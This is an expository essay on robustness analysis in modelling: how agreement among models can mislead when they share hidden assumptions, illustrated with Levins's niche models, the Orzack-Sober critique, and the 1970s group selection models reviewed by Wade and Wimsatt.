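# Robustness analysis and its failure when models share assumptions

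## What robustness analysis is

Robustness analysis is the practice of checking whether a result holds across several models, methods or measurements that differ in their assumptions. Ecologists do it when they derive one prediction from several sets of equations, and experimenters do it when they measure one quantity with two unrelated instruments. Both tend to trust a result more when the models or instruments agree. In *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, the philosopher Wimsatt (1981) grouped these practices together and argued that they all serve to distinguish the real from the illusory. He also described how they fail when researchers presume that their methods are independent but the methods share a flaw, which makes the agreement much weaker evidence than it seemed.

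### Why scientists use false models

In a well-known model by the economist Thomas Schelling, the members of two equally large groups start out scattered over a checkerboard. As Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen explain in *Robustness analysis* (2023), the board ends up divided into uniform neighbourhoods even when each agent has only a mild preference, wanting a third of its neighbours to come from its own group.

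A model might represent a city as a checkerboard with two groups of the same size, although no city is a checkerboard and few contain exactly two equal groups. Such assumptions are idealizations, which the modeller knows are false but makes to keep the model simple. A model without them is usually worse. Levins (1966) estimated in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology* that a faithful model of a few interacting species might take a hundred simultaneous equations and hundreds of measurements, and that its solution would mean nothing to the person who obtained it.

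Idealizations do less harm when a model rests on a well-tested theory. An engineer who ignores air resistance can use Newtonian mechanics to estimate roughly how large the error is. Weisberg (2005) points out in *Robustness Analysis* that population biologists have no comparable theory, so they cannot calculate how far each simplification distorts the answer. Most of social science lacks such a theory too. When Schelling's model produces segregation, the cause may be the mild preference or the grid. Running the model again will not show which, but changing the grid while keeping the preference the same might.

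### Shared sources and shared assumptions

Suppose four newspapers report that a bear walked across a school campus. The four reports together are strong evidence if each reporter spoke to a different student who saw the bear, but they are little better than one report if all four reporters spoke to the same student.

The bear is a robust result here, meaning that all the compared methods agree on it. In the second case, the student's honesty and eyesight are a shared assumption. Every report relies on them, so comparing the reports cannot test them. Pseudo-robustness is agreement that looks like independent support but comes from an unnoticed shared assumption.

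Two methods are more independent the less an error in one changes the chance that the other is wrong. Four students who all looked at the same large dog in the same bad light are separate witnesses but not very independent, because the light could mislead all of them.

Models differ from newspapers in that some of the sharing is deliberate. Modellers who want to know what a cause does will put that cause into every model and vary the rest. The shared assumptions that are meant to describe the real cause are the common core. Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, set out the logic. Write C for the core, V₁, V₂ and so on for the parts that vary, and R for the result. Then:

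- C and V₁ together imply R, C and V₂ together imply R, and so on down the list.
- It follows that C, together with "V₁ or V₂ or V₃ …", implies R.
- If the list covers every admissible alternative, one of the V's must hold, and C implies R without further help.

In practice, a list of V's almost never covers every alternative. For such lists, Levins claims only that the wider the range of V's, the more confidence a modeller can have that R comes from C. Even a complete list would establish only "if C, then R". Modellers need observations to find out whether C is true of any actual forest or city, as Levins said.

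A problem arises when every model happens to contain the same idealization. The idealization is not part of the core, because nobody believes it. But without a model that drops or changes it, the comparison does not show whether R depends on it.

People do not always notice a shared source, even when it is clearly visible. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave American adults invented news articles about the Japanese economy. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same mix, except that the four optimistic articles all cited the same expert. A third read one optimistic article and one pessimistic one. Compared with the third group, confidence that the economy would improve was 15 points higher in the first group and 13 points higher in the second, on a 100-point scale.

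When the claim was about a bear sighting instead of the economy, the gains were 23 points for separate witnesses and only 4 for a single one, so people can discount a shared source when the claim is about something a bystander would see. The economic result has had a mixed record since. FORRT's *The Illusion of Consensus*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists one attempt, from 2023, which failed. UNSW's *How can we get better at telling misinformation from reliable expert consensus?* (2022) describes experiments with tweets in which people favoured independent sources when the independence was unambiguous, though they still gave the repeated source some extra credit. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus*, a study using a mock social media feed, independent sources gained an advantage over a repeated source only as the number of claims grew.

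### How much agreement is worth

Probability theory gives a way to say how much credit the extra reports deserve. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Odds are the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, and evidence changes them by multiplication:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

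Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a bear was on campus, so the prior odds are 1:4. Suppose also that a student would report a bear 80% of the time if there was one, and 20% of the time if there wasn't, because of dogs, jokes or bad light. The likelihood ratio of one report is then 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, which raises the odds from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%.

If a second student's errors have nothing to do with the first's, the second report multiplies the odds by 4 again. Four such reports have a joint likelihood ratio of 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 = 256, which brings the odds to 64 to 1, or a little over 98%. If four newspapers all quote the same student, the first article still has a ratio of 4, but each later one has a ratio of 1, because it would carry the same story whether or not there had been a bear. The later articles should therefore leave the reader's probability at 50%.

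The reader usually does not know which of these situations holds. Suppose the reader thinks there is a 50% chance that all the reports go back to one student. The joint likelihood ratio of n agreeing reports is then the average of 0.8 and 0.8ⁿ, divided by the average of 0.2 and 0.2ⁿ.

| Agreeing reports | Separate witnesses | Even chance of one shared witness | One shared witness |
|---|---|---|---|
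| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 16 | 6 | 4 |
| 3 | 64 | 6.3 | 4 |
| 4 | 256 | 6 | 4 |
| 10 | about 1 million | 4.5 | 4 |

Surprisingly, the ratio in the middle column barely rises, and it falls after the third report. Ten independent witnesses who are each right 80% of the time would all report a real bear only about 11% of the time, so unanimity among ten is a sign that they share a source. More agreement helps little here, and it is more useful to find out where the reports came from.

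Wimsatt made a related calculation about arguments. If three derivations each have a 10% chance of being faulty, and the faults are independent, the chance that all three are faulty is 0.1³, or one in a thousand. By contrast, a single chain of a hundred steps, each with a 1% chance of error, has only about a 37% chance of being entirely right. Wimsatt therefore preferred many short routes to a conclusion over one long one. But the one-in-a-thousand figure depends on the faults being independent. If all three derivations rest on one premise that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all three fail is at least 10%.

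### Three practices under one name

There are several kinds of "robustness", and Woodward (2006), in *Some varieties of robustness*, warned against applying the considerations that support one kind to another. Three practices matter most here.

The simplest form of robustness analysis is to vary a model's parameters, the numbers that go into it. In Schelling's model, a researcher can change the size of the board or the population. A later version also lets agents look further than their immediate neighbours, and a researcher can try every distance up to the width of the board. If segregation appears every time, it does not depend on one particular choice of number, and a modeller who cannot measure how far real householders look can stop worrying about it. But every run still uses a checkerboard, and as Houkes and colleagues argue, the result supports a conclusion about a real city only if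 there is reason to think that a correct model of the city lies somewhere in the range tested.

A deeper test is to vary the model's structure, by removing or replacing an assumption, to find out which parts of the model the result depends on. Houkes and colleagues give an example from models of how scientists share information while trying to find the better of two theories. In an early model by the philosopher Kevin Zollman, simulated scientists switched theories as soon as the evidence favoured the rival. Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja added inertia, so that the scientists held on to a favoured theory for a while, to learn which kinds of inquiry Zollman's results apply to.

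A modeller can also rebuild a model in a different mathematical framework, for instance by replacing equations for whole populations with a simulation of individuals. In *The Robust Volterra Principle*, Weisberg and Reisman (2008) call this representational robustness and distinguish it from parameter and structural robustness. When a team including Frey and Šešelja tried it on Zollman's results, using a model built around arguments and counterarguments, the results did not reappear. Such a failure can be more informative than another success. This one allowed the team to identify assumptions in its own model, absent from the earlier ones, that made the difference.

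Structural variation always leaves some assumptions fixed. To test the assumptions made for mathematical convenience, the modeller has to keep the causal assumptions fixed, and testing the causal assumptions usually means keeping the mathematical ones fixed. Even models in different frameworks must share the same core, or they would not be models of the same thing.

The third practice is measuring one quantity, or detecting one object, by different methods. Wimsatt lists the ordinary example of a person finding the edge of an object by sight and then by touch. Sight and touch go wrong for different reasons, so an edge that both find in the same place is unlikely to be a trick of the light. Agreement between methods can show that a value is not an artefact of one instrument, but it cannot reveal an error common to all of them, such as one caused by calibrating every instrument in a laboratory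 against the same faulty standard.

### When models agree

The arithmetic of odds fits measurement fairly well, but applying it to models is much more contentious because a derivation does not depend on the world as a measurement does. A thermometer would have given a different reading if the water had been colder, whereas Schelling's assumptions imply segregation on the board regardless of what happens in real cities.

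The philosophers Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober made this point against Levins in 1993. As Weisberg reconstructs their argument, if at least one of the agreeing models is known to be true, the result is true. If all of them are false, or if nobody knows whether any is true, their agreement is no evidence either way. Modellers use robustness analysis precisely when all their models are idealized, so it would seem to fail whenever they need it. Levins replied that the argument treats a partly true model as simply false, when the purpose of comparing models is to find out what follows from the true part.

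According to Lehtinen, in *Inferential rules for confirmatory robustness*, Sober and Orzack, now with Brian McLoone, made a newer version of the objection in 2025, based on the likelihood ratio. They argued that accounts of confirmation by robustness treat tautologies as evidence. If a set of equations implies R, that implication is a mathematical truth. An ideal reasoner would give it probability 1 whether or not R holds in the world, so its likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds of R do not change.

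Lehtinen answers that modellers are not ideal reasoners. They do not know in advance what their equations imply, so when a suspect assumption turns out to be dispensable, they learn that the core is more tightly linked to the result than they had reason to think. He accepts that this is not yet empirical support, which requires some connection between the core and observation. For example, the same core might also yield another result that observation has confirmed. This seems right, and it fits what Levins said about the conditional. Robustness analysis can strengthen "if C, then R", but the evidence for C has to come from somewhere else. If the result depends on an idealization that nobody varied, even the conditional is in doubt.

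Agreement among models can give reason to believe a result, or it can only reflect what the models have in common. Biologists have had to work out which is the case for results about natural selection, economists for why industries cluster, and climate scientists for warming. Value extrapolation estimates what a person or group would value after a specified process of improved reflection. The same question would arise there if someone repeated the estimate from different starting points and the answers agreed.

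## Levins's models of species in changing environments

In the 1960s two branches of population biology were merging. Population geneticists studied the genes of a single species and usually assumed a constant environment, while population ecologists studied several species in a varying environment but ignored evolution. Levins wanted models that covered both fields. Since a faithful model would have been unusable, he had to decide which simplifications were safe.

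Whether a shared assumption does harm depends on the question the models are meant to answer. J. B. S. Haldane, Ronald Fisher and Sewall Wright, who founded mathematical population genetics, all assumed a constant environment although they knew that real ones vary. They wanted to find out whether weak natural selection could account for evolutionary change. The assumption did no harm there, because if the advantage of a gene varies between 0.1% and 1%, its effect lies somewhere between the effects of those two constant values. The same assumption would invalidate a study of how species adapt to variable environments, and agreement among any number of constant-environment models would not reveal the problem.

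### Generality, realism and precision

A modeller would like a model to apply to many systems, to describe them realistically and to give exact predictions. Levins argued that nobody can maximize generality, realism and precision together, and he described three strategies, each of which gives one of them up:

- Many fishery biologists gave up generality. They measured the few quantities that mattered for the short-term behaviour of one organism and computed testable numbers for that case.
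- Most physicists who moved into biology gave up realism. They used simple, general equations that left out time lags and crowding, and hoped that the errors would largely cancel.
- Levins and the ecologist Robert MacArthur gave up precision. They often worked with graphs, assuming only that a curve rises or falls, or bends one way or the other. Their predictions were comparisons, for instance between tropical and temperate species.

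The last strategy suits robustness analysis well because models with different equations rarely give the same number but can easily agree on which of two quantities is larger.

Orzack and Sober (1993), in *A Critical Assessment of Levins's The Strategy of Model Building*, disputed the trade-off. As Levins describes it, they compared two equations for the growth of a population of size N, dN/dt = rN and dN/dt = rN + aN². The second reduces to the first when a = 0, so they counted it as more general, although it also takes more into account. Levins answered that he had never denied that a poor model can improve in every respect at once, but that in a good model a large gain in one respect requires a loss in another. He also denied that zero is just another value of a, because a biologist who adds a term for crowding has to look for crowding and measure it.

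Adding detail can even make a model less realistic. A model can fairly represent plant growth as depending on "nutrients", but one that lists only zinc and magnesium implies that nitrogen doesn't matter.

### Why uncertain environments favour broad niches

A species' niche is roughly the range of conditions and resources it can use. Levins proposed that in an uncertain environment species will evolve broad niches and tend toward polymorphism, meaning that one population contains several distinct types. He derived this from three models.

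The first model has two environments, such as wet and dry. Each type of organism has conditions that suit it best, and its fitness, roughly the number of offspring it leaves, falls as conditions move away from these. Levins gave every type the same fitness curve and varied only the position of its peak.

He then drew each type as a point on a graph whose two axes show fitness in each of two environments. A population that mixes two types lies on the straight line between their points. If the environments differ little relative to what one organism can tolerate, an intermediate type does well in both, and a mixture has no advantage over it. If they differ greatly, the intermediate type does badly in both, and a mixture of specialists can achieve a combination of fitnesses that no single type can.

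Which population does best also depends on how individuals experience the two environments. Let W₁ and W₂ be a population's fitness in wet and dry conditions, and p the share of conditions that are wet. If the patches are small enough that every individual passes through many wet and dry ones, the population grows at the average rate, pW₁ + (1 − p)W₂. If each generation lives in only wet or only dry conditions, growth multiplies across generations, and the typical rate is W₁ᵖ × W₂¹⁻ᵖ. Very low fitness in one environment therefore reduces growth much more when conditions vary between generations than when they vary between small patches.

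Suppose conditions are wet 70% of the time. A specialist leaves 2 offspring in the conditions that suit it and 0.2 in the others, and an intermediate type leaves 0.8 in both. The growth per generation is then:

| Population | Small wet and dry patches | Wet and dry years |
|---|---|---|
| All wet specialists | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Three-quarters wet specialists, one-quarter dry specialists | 1.28 | 1.19 |
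| All intermediate | 0.80 | 0.80 |

With small patches, the wet specialists do best. When some years are wet and others dry, the mixture does best. After twenty years it would be about 35 times its original size, while the wet specialists would have barely grown. If the environments were more alike, so that specialists left 1.6 offspring in the wrong conditions and the intermediate type left 1.9 in either, the intermediate type would do best in both cases.

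Levins's second model has a continuous range of environments instead of two. It leaves the shape of the fitness curve open but fixes the area under it at a total T, so that a species can do better in one environment only by doing worse in others. The problem is how best to divide T among the environments, given the frequency P(s) of each environment s.

Suppose a species divides a fixed total fitness T among environments, with fitness W(s) in environment s, which occurs with frequency P(s). When individuals average over many small patches, the best division puts all of T into the most common environment. When the environment varies over time, fitnesses multiply, so the best division maximizes the average of log W(s). A little extra fitness in environment s raises this average in proportion to P(s)/W(s). At the best division this ratio is the same in every environment, since otherwise the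 species could gain by moving some fitness from one to another, so W(s) = T × P(s). If three kinds of year occur 50%, 30% and 20% of the time and T is 10, the best fitnesses are 5, 3 and 2. A more variable environment gives a flatter fitness curve and a broader niche. If the best curve is broader than any single type can achieve, the best population is polymorphic.

These two models differ a good deal. The first specifies how similar the environments are, while the second treats each as different from the rest, so that fitness in one contributes nothing to fitness in another. But Levins noted that both calculate the best possible population and leave out genetics, which can prevent a population from reaching the best mixture. The growth rates in the table, for example, assume that every generation starts with the same proportions of each type, which inheritance may not allow.

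He therefore built a third model, with one gene that comes in two variants. An individual can have two copies of the first variant, two of the second, or one of each. The rules of inheritance constrain the proportions of these three genotypes, which limits the population to a curve on the graph of fitnesses. Levins relied on Fisher's result that, under fairly general conditions, natural selection moves a population toward the gene frequencies with the highest average log fitness. When each individual lives in only one of the two environments, and the environments differ enough, selection again favours a broad niche and a polymorphic population.

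Levins did not state the biological assumption that his three models share. The most important candidate is that fitnesses multiply when the environment is uncertain. He also analysed each model for the case where individuals average over small patches. In that case, the first two models favour specialists if the environments are very different, and the third allows polymorphism only if individuals with one copy of each variant are fitter on average. This contrast is better evidence than the models' agreement alone, because it shows that changing the uncertainty changes the result.

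But the models also share assumptions that Levins did not vary. Each follows one species with no competitors, and fitness depends on the environment and never on how common a type is. Only the proportions of the environments count, so ten wet years followed by ten dry ones are equivalent to the same years in random order, although the order can matter. Levins recalled in 1993 that models with purely random environments were useless for studying whether responding to selection improves fitness. Populations could track their environment only in models where conditions resembled those shortly before.

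### An agreement that Levins rejected

In the same paper Levins gave an example of two models that agree on a result he did not believe. The result was that species with a high intrinsic rate of increase, r, have smaller average populations. It follows from the logistic equation, in which a population of size x grows until it reaches the number K that the environment can support:

dx/dt = rx(K − x)/K

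The biologist Egbert Leigh had shown that the result also holds in a system of many predator and prey species with no K. Levins found the same explanation behind the result in both models, so Leigh's very different model gives weaker support than it appears to. In the equations, a high r makes a population grow faster when it is small and crash faster when it is too large. Nobody had meant r to describe crashes, and whether fast-breeding species really crash faster depends on how they use their resources.

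The result, which Levins called a fragile theorem, also fails after a small change to the logistic equation. Suppose outside predators kill a constant fraction h of the population per unit of time, which adds the term −hx. The population now settles at K(1 − h/r), which rises with r. With K = 1,000 and h = 0.1, it settles at 500 when r is 0.2 and at 800 when r is 0.5.

This is a case of pseudo-robustness. Levins discovered it by working out why the models agreed and whether that reason had anything to do with biology; just counting the models that agreed would not have revealed it.

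### The objection from false models

Levins summed up his method in the phrase "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". Orzack and Sober doubted that lies could lead to truth in this way, and were unsure what "independent" meant.

As Weisberg describes their argument, Orzack and Sober started from Levins's claim that a theorem that is not robust cannot be asserted as a biological fact. They took this to mean that robustness is itself evidence of truth, separate from observation. They defined a robust theorem as a statement R that follows logically from every model in a set. A biologist who knows that at least one of the models is true can conclude that R is true, without knowing which model it is. Orzack and Sober argued that if the biologist does not know that at least one is true, the models' agreement is no evidence for R.

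Biologists sometimes know that one of a set of models is accurate. For example, they might know that a bird on an island came from one of two mainland populations and have an accurate model for each. But idealized models are false by design, and false assumptions can imply either true or false conclusions.

The niche models show how false models could agree on a false conclusion. In the example with wet and dry years, suppose another species competes for the dry-year resources, so that dry specialists leave only 0.5 offspring in a dry year instead of 2. The mixed population's growth then falls from 1.19 to 0.92, while the wet specialists' growth stays at 1.00. No mixture of the two types does better than the wet specialists alone, so the uncertain environment now favours a narrow niche. None of Levins's three models includes a competitor, so all three would still predict a broad one.

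Greater independence between the models might seem to solve this problem. Bycroft (2010) argues in *Going Outside the Model* that independence was Orzack and Sober's real concern, and that Levins and Weisberg missed it because they concentrated on the role of data.

Independence between models is hard to define. A model's errors are not a matter of chance, as a witness's can be, because its assumptions determine its results. Independence cannot be purely logical either. Two statements are logically independent if the truth of one leaves undecided whether the other is true, but Levins's first model has two environments and his second has a continuous range, so if one is literally true of a place, the other is false.

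Later philosophers tried to define independence by what a modeller expects. According to Lehtinen, a proposal from 2010 required that deriving R with one simplifying assumption should not change a modeller's expectation of deriving it with another. Margherita Harris objected in 2021 that the first derivation will change this expectation, because both derivations contain the same core. *Derivational Robustness and Independence* concedes this point, and also that a set of models implying a result does not show the result to be true, but still defends robustness analysis as useful. This seems to be the right concession, because it gives up the comparison with independent witnesses that made agreement between false models look so impressive.

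### Levins's reply

Levins answered that Orzack and Sober had analysed the wrong argument, because he was asking what follows from the core C. If C combined with any one of the varying parts V₁, V₂ and so on implies R, and the V's cover every possibility, then C alone implies R.

The argument is an ordinary proof by cases. The same method proves that n² + n is even for every whole number n. The core is that n is a whole number, V₁ is that n is even, and V₂ is that n is odd. If n is even, n² and n are both even, and so is their sum. If n is odd, both are odd, and the sum of two odd numbers is even. Every whole number is even or odd, so the claim holds for all of them.

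In this form the reply is valid, but it is closer to Orzack and Sober's position than it looks. If the V's cover every possibility, one of them must be true. If C is also true, then the model that combines C with that V is true, and Orzack and Sober already accepted the inference in that case. Levins's version does add something, because a modeller can establish "if C, then R" before knowing whether C is true. But if every V is a false simplification, the list omits the true possibility and so cannot be complete, however long it is.

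When the list is incomplete, the conclusion no longer follows by logic alone. For example, the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n holds in all forty cases from n = 0 to n = 39, but those cases all have n below 40. At n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

Levins thought that a wide but incomplete range of V's could still support the claim that C usually implies R, which is not an exciting theorem but "may be good biology". This is reasonable if the V's resemble a fair sample of the possibilities. But modellers tend to choose V's that keep the mathematics manageable, and the assumptions that make a model solvable may be the ones that produce the result.

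The kind of assumption that modellers vary also matters. Lehtinen points out that replacing an assumption everyone already expected to be irrelevant adds almost nothing. Fuller (2025), in *Tractability assumptions and derivational robustness, a match made in heaven?*, argues that assumptions made for convenience raise several worries, and that robustness analysis cannot settle them all.

Levins's notation also hides the problem of shared idealizations. In one sentence, he defined C both as the common part of all the models and as the relationships that the modeller is confident of or wants to test, but these can differ. All three niche models assume that there are no competitors, though Levins was not testing this assumption and did not believe it was true everywhere. If F is such an assumption, the models show only that C and F together imply R, until a modeller builds one without F. Levins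 dropped one such assumption when he included genetics in his third model.

Even if C implies R without help, C may be false. Suppose being a generalist has no disadvantage, so that one type leaves 2 offspring in both wet and dry conditions. Then the assumption that a species does better in one environment only by doing worse in another is false. The broad niche still wins when years vary, but it does just as well when they don't, so its success no longer depends on uncertainty.

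Levins insisted that observation is needed twice, first when the modeller chooses a core of shared assumptions and plausible alternatives for the rest, and later when someone tests the predictions. Weisberg later developed a four-step procedure for robustness analysis that includes interpreting the mathematics empirically.

Testing the niche theorem would require a way to measure how broad a niche is. In 1966 Levins proposed two measures and used them to calculate how evenly each of ten kinds of fruit fly, from 21 collections in Puerto Rico, was spread across the seasons. *Drosophila latifasciaeformis* had the broadest niche by both measures, but which species came second depended on the measure. Levins did not compare these breadths with how uncertain each species' environment was, so he did not test whether uncertainty broadens niches.

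## Group selection models that shared a hidden assumption

Levins exposed a false agreement between two models by asking why they gave the same result. By the late 1970s, a dozen models of group selection all implied that it could rarely matter in evolution, and biologists had trusted this agreement for years before anyone asked what explained it. Wimsatt used this episode as the main example in his 1981 paper.

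### Robustness as a test of what is real

Wimsatt took the word "robustness" from Levins and much of the idea from the psychologist Donald Campbell. In 1958 Campbell had proposed testing whether a social group is a real entity or only a convenient label by looking for its boundaries with several methods and checking whether the boundaries coincide.

Wimsatt also wanted researchers to explain any cases where their methods disagree, since a failure to agree can be misleading. To get clearer pictures of Mars, space scientists combined many images so that random noise averaged out and permanent features added up. This also erased Deimos, one of the planet's moons, because it was in a different place in each image. The scientists knew that Deimos existed and adjusted their program to find it.

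Agreement can also be misleading. In 1959, Campbell and Donald Fiske warned psychologists about method bias, in which tests of different traits give correlated scores only because they share a method. If two questionnaires both ask people to agree or disagree with statements, people who tend to agree will score high on both. Wimsatt extended the warning to models and derivations, and called the resulting agreement pseudo-robustness. He thought even the best investigators could overlook it for a long time.

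### What group selection is

Natural selection usually works through differences between individuals. In group selection, it works through differences between groups, because groups with some heritable trait start more new groups than others do or die out less often. In the 1960s the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards used group selection to explain why animals might limit their own breeding. He argued that a population that bred without restraint would strip its food supply and starve, while restrained populations would survive.

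George Williams and other biologists objected that cheaters would ruin such an arrangement. If every bird in a population rears two chicks when it could rear four, a mutant that rears four leaves twice as many offspring as its neighbours, and its descendants take over. Individuals also reproduce quickly, so the takeover may be complete long before the population runs out of food (Sinervo 1997, *Levels of Selection*). The ornithologist David Lack offered a simpler explanation for restraint, arguing that it can benefit the individual (Sterelny, *Return of the group*). A bird that lays fewer eggs might, for example, be able to feed all of its chicks.

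Biologists call a trait altruistic if it lowers the fitness of the individual that has it and raises the fitness of others. Altruists do worse than selfish individuals within any mixed group, but groups with many altruists do better than groups with few. Whether altruism spreads depends on which effect is larger.

The mathematical models of the 1960s and 1970s were meant to settle this. They all allowed group selection, but almost all predicted significant effects only for extreme parameter values, which should be rare in nature. The modellers, some of whom were sympathetic to group selection, made different simplifying assumptions. The result looked robust by Levins's standard, and most leading theorists accepted it.

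### Wade's flour beetles

In an experiment published in 1976, the biologist Michael Wade tested the conclusion on *Tribolium castaneum*, a small flour beetle that eats its own species' eggs. The trait he selected was the number of adults in a population, which he counted every 37 days. In one treatment he founded the next set of populations from the largest ones, and in another from the smallest. In a control treatment he did not select among populations, so only selection among individuals within each one could act.

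Over nine rounds, the average control population fell from more than 200 adults to about 50. Wade attributed the decline to individual selection. Cannibalism could have this effect, since a beetle gains by eating other beetles' eggs while the population shrinks. The populations under group selection responded within three or four generations, and at times differed from the controls by more than 200%. Group selection for large populations therefore worked even though individual selection was reducing population size.

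This seemed to contradict every published model. But a model shows only what follows from its assumptions, so the models and the beetle results could both be right if the experiment violated an assumption of the models. Wade reexamined the models to look for such an assumption.

### What twelve models had in common

Wade's review, published in 1978, covered twelve models and found five assumptions that many of them shared:

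- A single gene with two variants controls the trait.
- Colonists from all groups mix together before they found new groups.
- Groups differ in how long they last but not in how fast they produce new groups.
- The differences between groups come mainly from genetic drift, which is random change in gene frequencies.
- Individual selection and group selection favour opposite traits.

Five of the models made all five assumptions, and the other seven made at least three. Wimsatt reports that all five assumptions are biologically unrealistic and that each one alone makes group selection look much weaker.

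One assumption is that groups differ in how long they last but all start the same number of new groups. If some groups instead start five new groups before they die and others start one, then after three rounds the first kind has 125 descendants for every one of the second kind's. Models with this assumption leave that effect out, although biologists since Darwin have known that differences in reproduction affect selection much more strongly than differences in lifespan.

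Group selection that relies on drift is restricted to very small groups, because drift creates little difference between larger ones for selection to act on. If a gene variant has a frequency of 50%, drawing 100 gene copies at random typically moves the frequency by about 5 percentage points, and drawing 10 moves it by about 16.

Modelling a trait with a single gene leaves out interactions. Wade's experiments showed that individual and group selection both acted on traits that many genes influence. Nearly all the models also treated genetic effects as additive, meaning that each gene contributes a fixed amount whatever the other genes are (Goodnight 2005, *Multilevel selection*). The size of a beetle population depends partly on how particular beetles affect one another. Breeding from a whole population can preserve a good combination of beetles, whereas breeding from the best individuals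 breaks it up.

The assumption that individual and group selection conflict is more defensible. A modeller who asks whether altruism can evolve has to make it, since altruism is by definition a trait that individual selection opposes. But the assumption is misleading when the question is how much group selection matters in general. Winther, Wade and Dimond (2013), in *Pluralism in evolutionary controversies*, distinguish altruism from the cases that interested Sewall Wright. In those cases, groups with better combinations of genes send out more migrants and so spread traits that are good for individuals too. Individual and group selection can then work in the same direction, and models of altruism provide no evidence about how often that happens.

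The agreement of the twelve models could mislead even if no single assumption appeared in all of them. Each model made at least three of the five assumptions, so any two models shared at least one. Each assumption weakens group selection by itself, so a modeller who replaced just one would probably have obtained the usual result again and taken it as further confirmation. Varying one assumption at a time, the normal way to test a model's structure, works badly when several others bias the result in the same direction.

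### How mixing removes differences between groups

The assumption that colonists mix is usually called the migrant pool. Goodnight contrasts it with the propagule pool that Wade used in his beetle experiments, in which all the founders of each new group come from one old group.

A hypothetical population is divided into many groups of 100 members each. Half of the groups contain 80 altruists and 20 selfish individuals, and the other half contain 20 altruists and 80 selfish individuals. A selfish individual leaves 2 offspring plus 4 times the share of altruists in its group. An altruist leaves one fewer than a selfish individual in the same group.

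In a group of 100 with 80 altruists, each altruist leaves 4.2 offspring and each selfish member leaves 5.2, for a total of 440. In a group of 100 with 20 altruists, the numbers are 1.8 and 2.8, for a total of 260. The share of altruists falls in both groups, from 80% to 76% and from 20% to 14%. But the group with more altruists produces more offspring, so the share of altruists in the whole population rises from 50% to 53%.

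The outcome then depends on how the offspring form new groups. If they stay with others from the same group, some new groups start with 76% altruists and others with 14%. If they all mix first, every new group starts with about 53%, and chance typically shifts this by only about 5 percentage points in groups of 100. After mixing, selfish individuals still have their advantage within each group, but little difference between groups remains to offset it.

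| Generation | Altruists, founders from one group | Altruists, founders from a mixed pool |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 53% | 53% |
| 2 | 56% | 46% |
| 3 | 58% | 39% |
| 4 | 57% | 31% |

Even without mixing, the altruists start to decline in the fourth generation, because their share falls inside every group. They could keep spreading only if something kept creating new differences between groups. Founding each group with only a few individuals could do this, since some groups would then consist entirely of altruists by chance.

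The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule for the evolution of altruism gives the same answer. It states that altruism spreads if

cost / benefit < r

where the cost is what the altruist loses, the benefit is what others gain, and r is usually the genetic relatedness between them. Goodnight argues that r is more generally the proportion of the total variation that lies between groups. In the example an altruist gives up one offspring and adds four to its group, so cost divided by benefit is 0.25. At the start r is 0.36, and altruists increase. After mixing, r is about 0.01, and they decline.

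Wimsatt compared the migrant pool to blending inheritance, the old theory that offspring are an average of their parents. If inheritance worked this way and mating were random, variation would halve every generation, leaving about 3% after five generations. Ronald Fisher showed in 1930 that this would make evolution practically impossible. A migrant pool removes the variation between groups even faster, because each new group is an average of all the old groups instead of just two.

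### Later experiments

Goodnight lists twelve laboratory studies of group selection, including Wade's, and all of them found a significant response. The response was always larger than the classical models suggested.

One of these studies tested every combination of individual and group selection on leaf area in *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small weed. Goodnight grew nine populations of 16 plants in each treatment. For group selection, he bred from the three populations with the largest average leaf area, the three with the smallest, or three chosen at random. Within those populations, he bred from the eight plants with the largest leaves, the eight with the smallest, or eight chosen at random. He could therefore detect group selection both when it opposed individual selection and when it reinforced it, without assuming that the two conflict.

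A second experiment tested whether interactions matter. Goodnight kept two species of flour beetle together in small communities and selected whole communities for a larger or smaller population, or for more or less emigration, of one species. The communities responded to selection, but when he measured each species alone, the differences between the selected lines disappeared. Finally, he put each selected species with beetles of the other species from an unselected stock. The differences in emigration came back, but the differences in population size did not.

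Population size therefore depended on the two species having been selected together. Selecting individuals could not have produced this result, because no single beetle carries the genes of both species. The experiment is good evidence that making genetic effects additive left something important out of the older models.

These studies show that groups can differ in heritable ways and that selecting groups can change them quickly. They provide much less evidence about how often this happens in nature. The experimenters chose which groups would reproduce, and in Wade's experiment they also kept the founders of each new group together. Wild populations may not meet either condition. The twelve studies also overlap, since Wade was an author of six and eight used *T. castaneum*. The other four used rats, chickens, microbes and *Arabidopsis*, so the response is not peculiar to one beetle. But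 more studies of the same kind would not show how wild animals colonize new places.

Stevens (2000), in *Experimental studies of group selection*, reviewed work on natural and manipulated populations of plants, insects and birds. Group selection occurred in every study and was often as strong as individual selection.

Biologists often look for group selection in the field with contextual analysis, which estimates how an individual's fitness depends on its own trait and, separately, on its group's average trait. If two similar plants do differently because their neighbours differ, the method counts the difference as group selection. This definition is broad enough to include, as Goodnight acknowledges, cases where every group has the same average fitness and individuals compete only within their groups. Critics who require some groups to reproduce more than others would not count such cases,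 so some of the disagreement about how common group selection is comes from differing definitions.

### Why biologists missed the assumptions

If twelve modellers had each tossed a coin to decide whether to make each of the five assumptions, the chance that all of them would make at least three would be 1 in 4,096. Wimsatt thought such a coincidence needed an explanation. Hostility to group selection could not fully explain it, because some of the modellers favoured group selection.

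Wimsatt's explanation was that the modelers shared heuristics, rules of thumb that save effort but do not guarantee a correct answer. He stressed that the errors a heuristic produces are systematic, so people who use the same one tend to make the same mistakes. He blamed the heuristics of reductionism, the strategy of explaining a system through its parts. These lead a researcher to oversimplify the parts' environment and to underestimate how much the simplification matters.

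One of them, according to a summary in *Reductionist research strategies and their biases*, is to describe a relational property as if it belonged to one thing alone. For example, the number of eggs a hen lays can depend on how the other hens in the cage treat her, but a breeder will record it as a fact about the hen.

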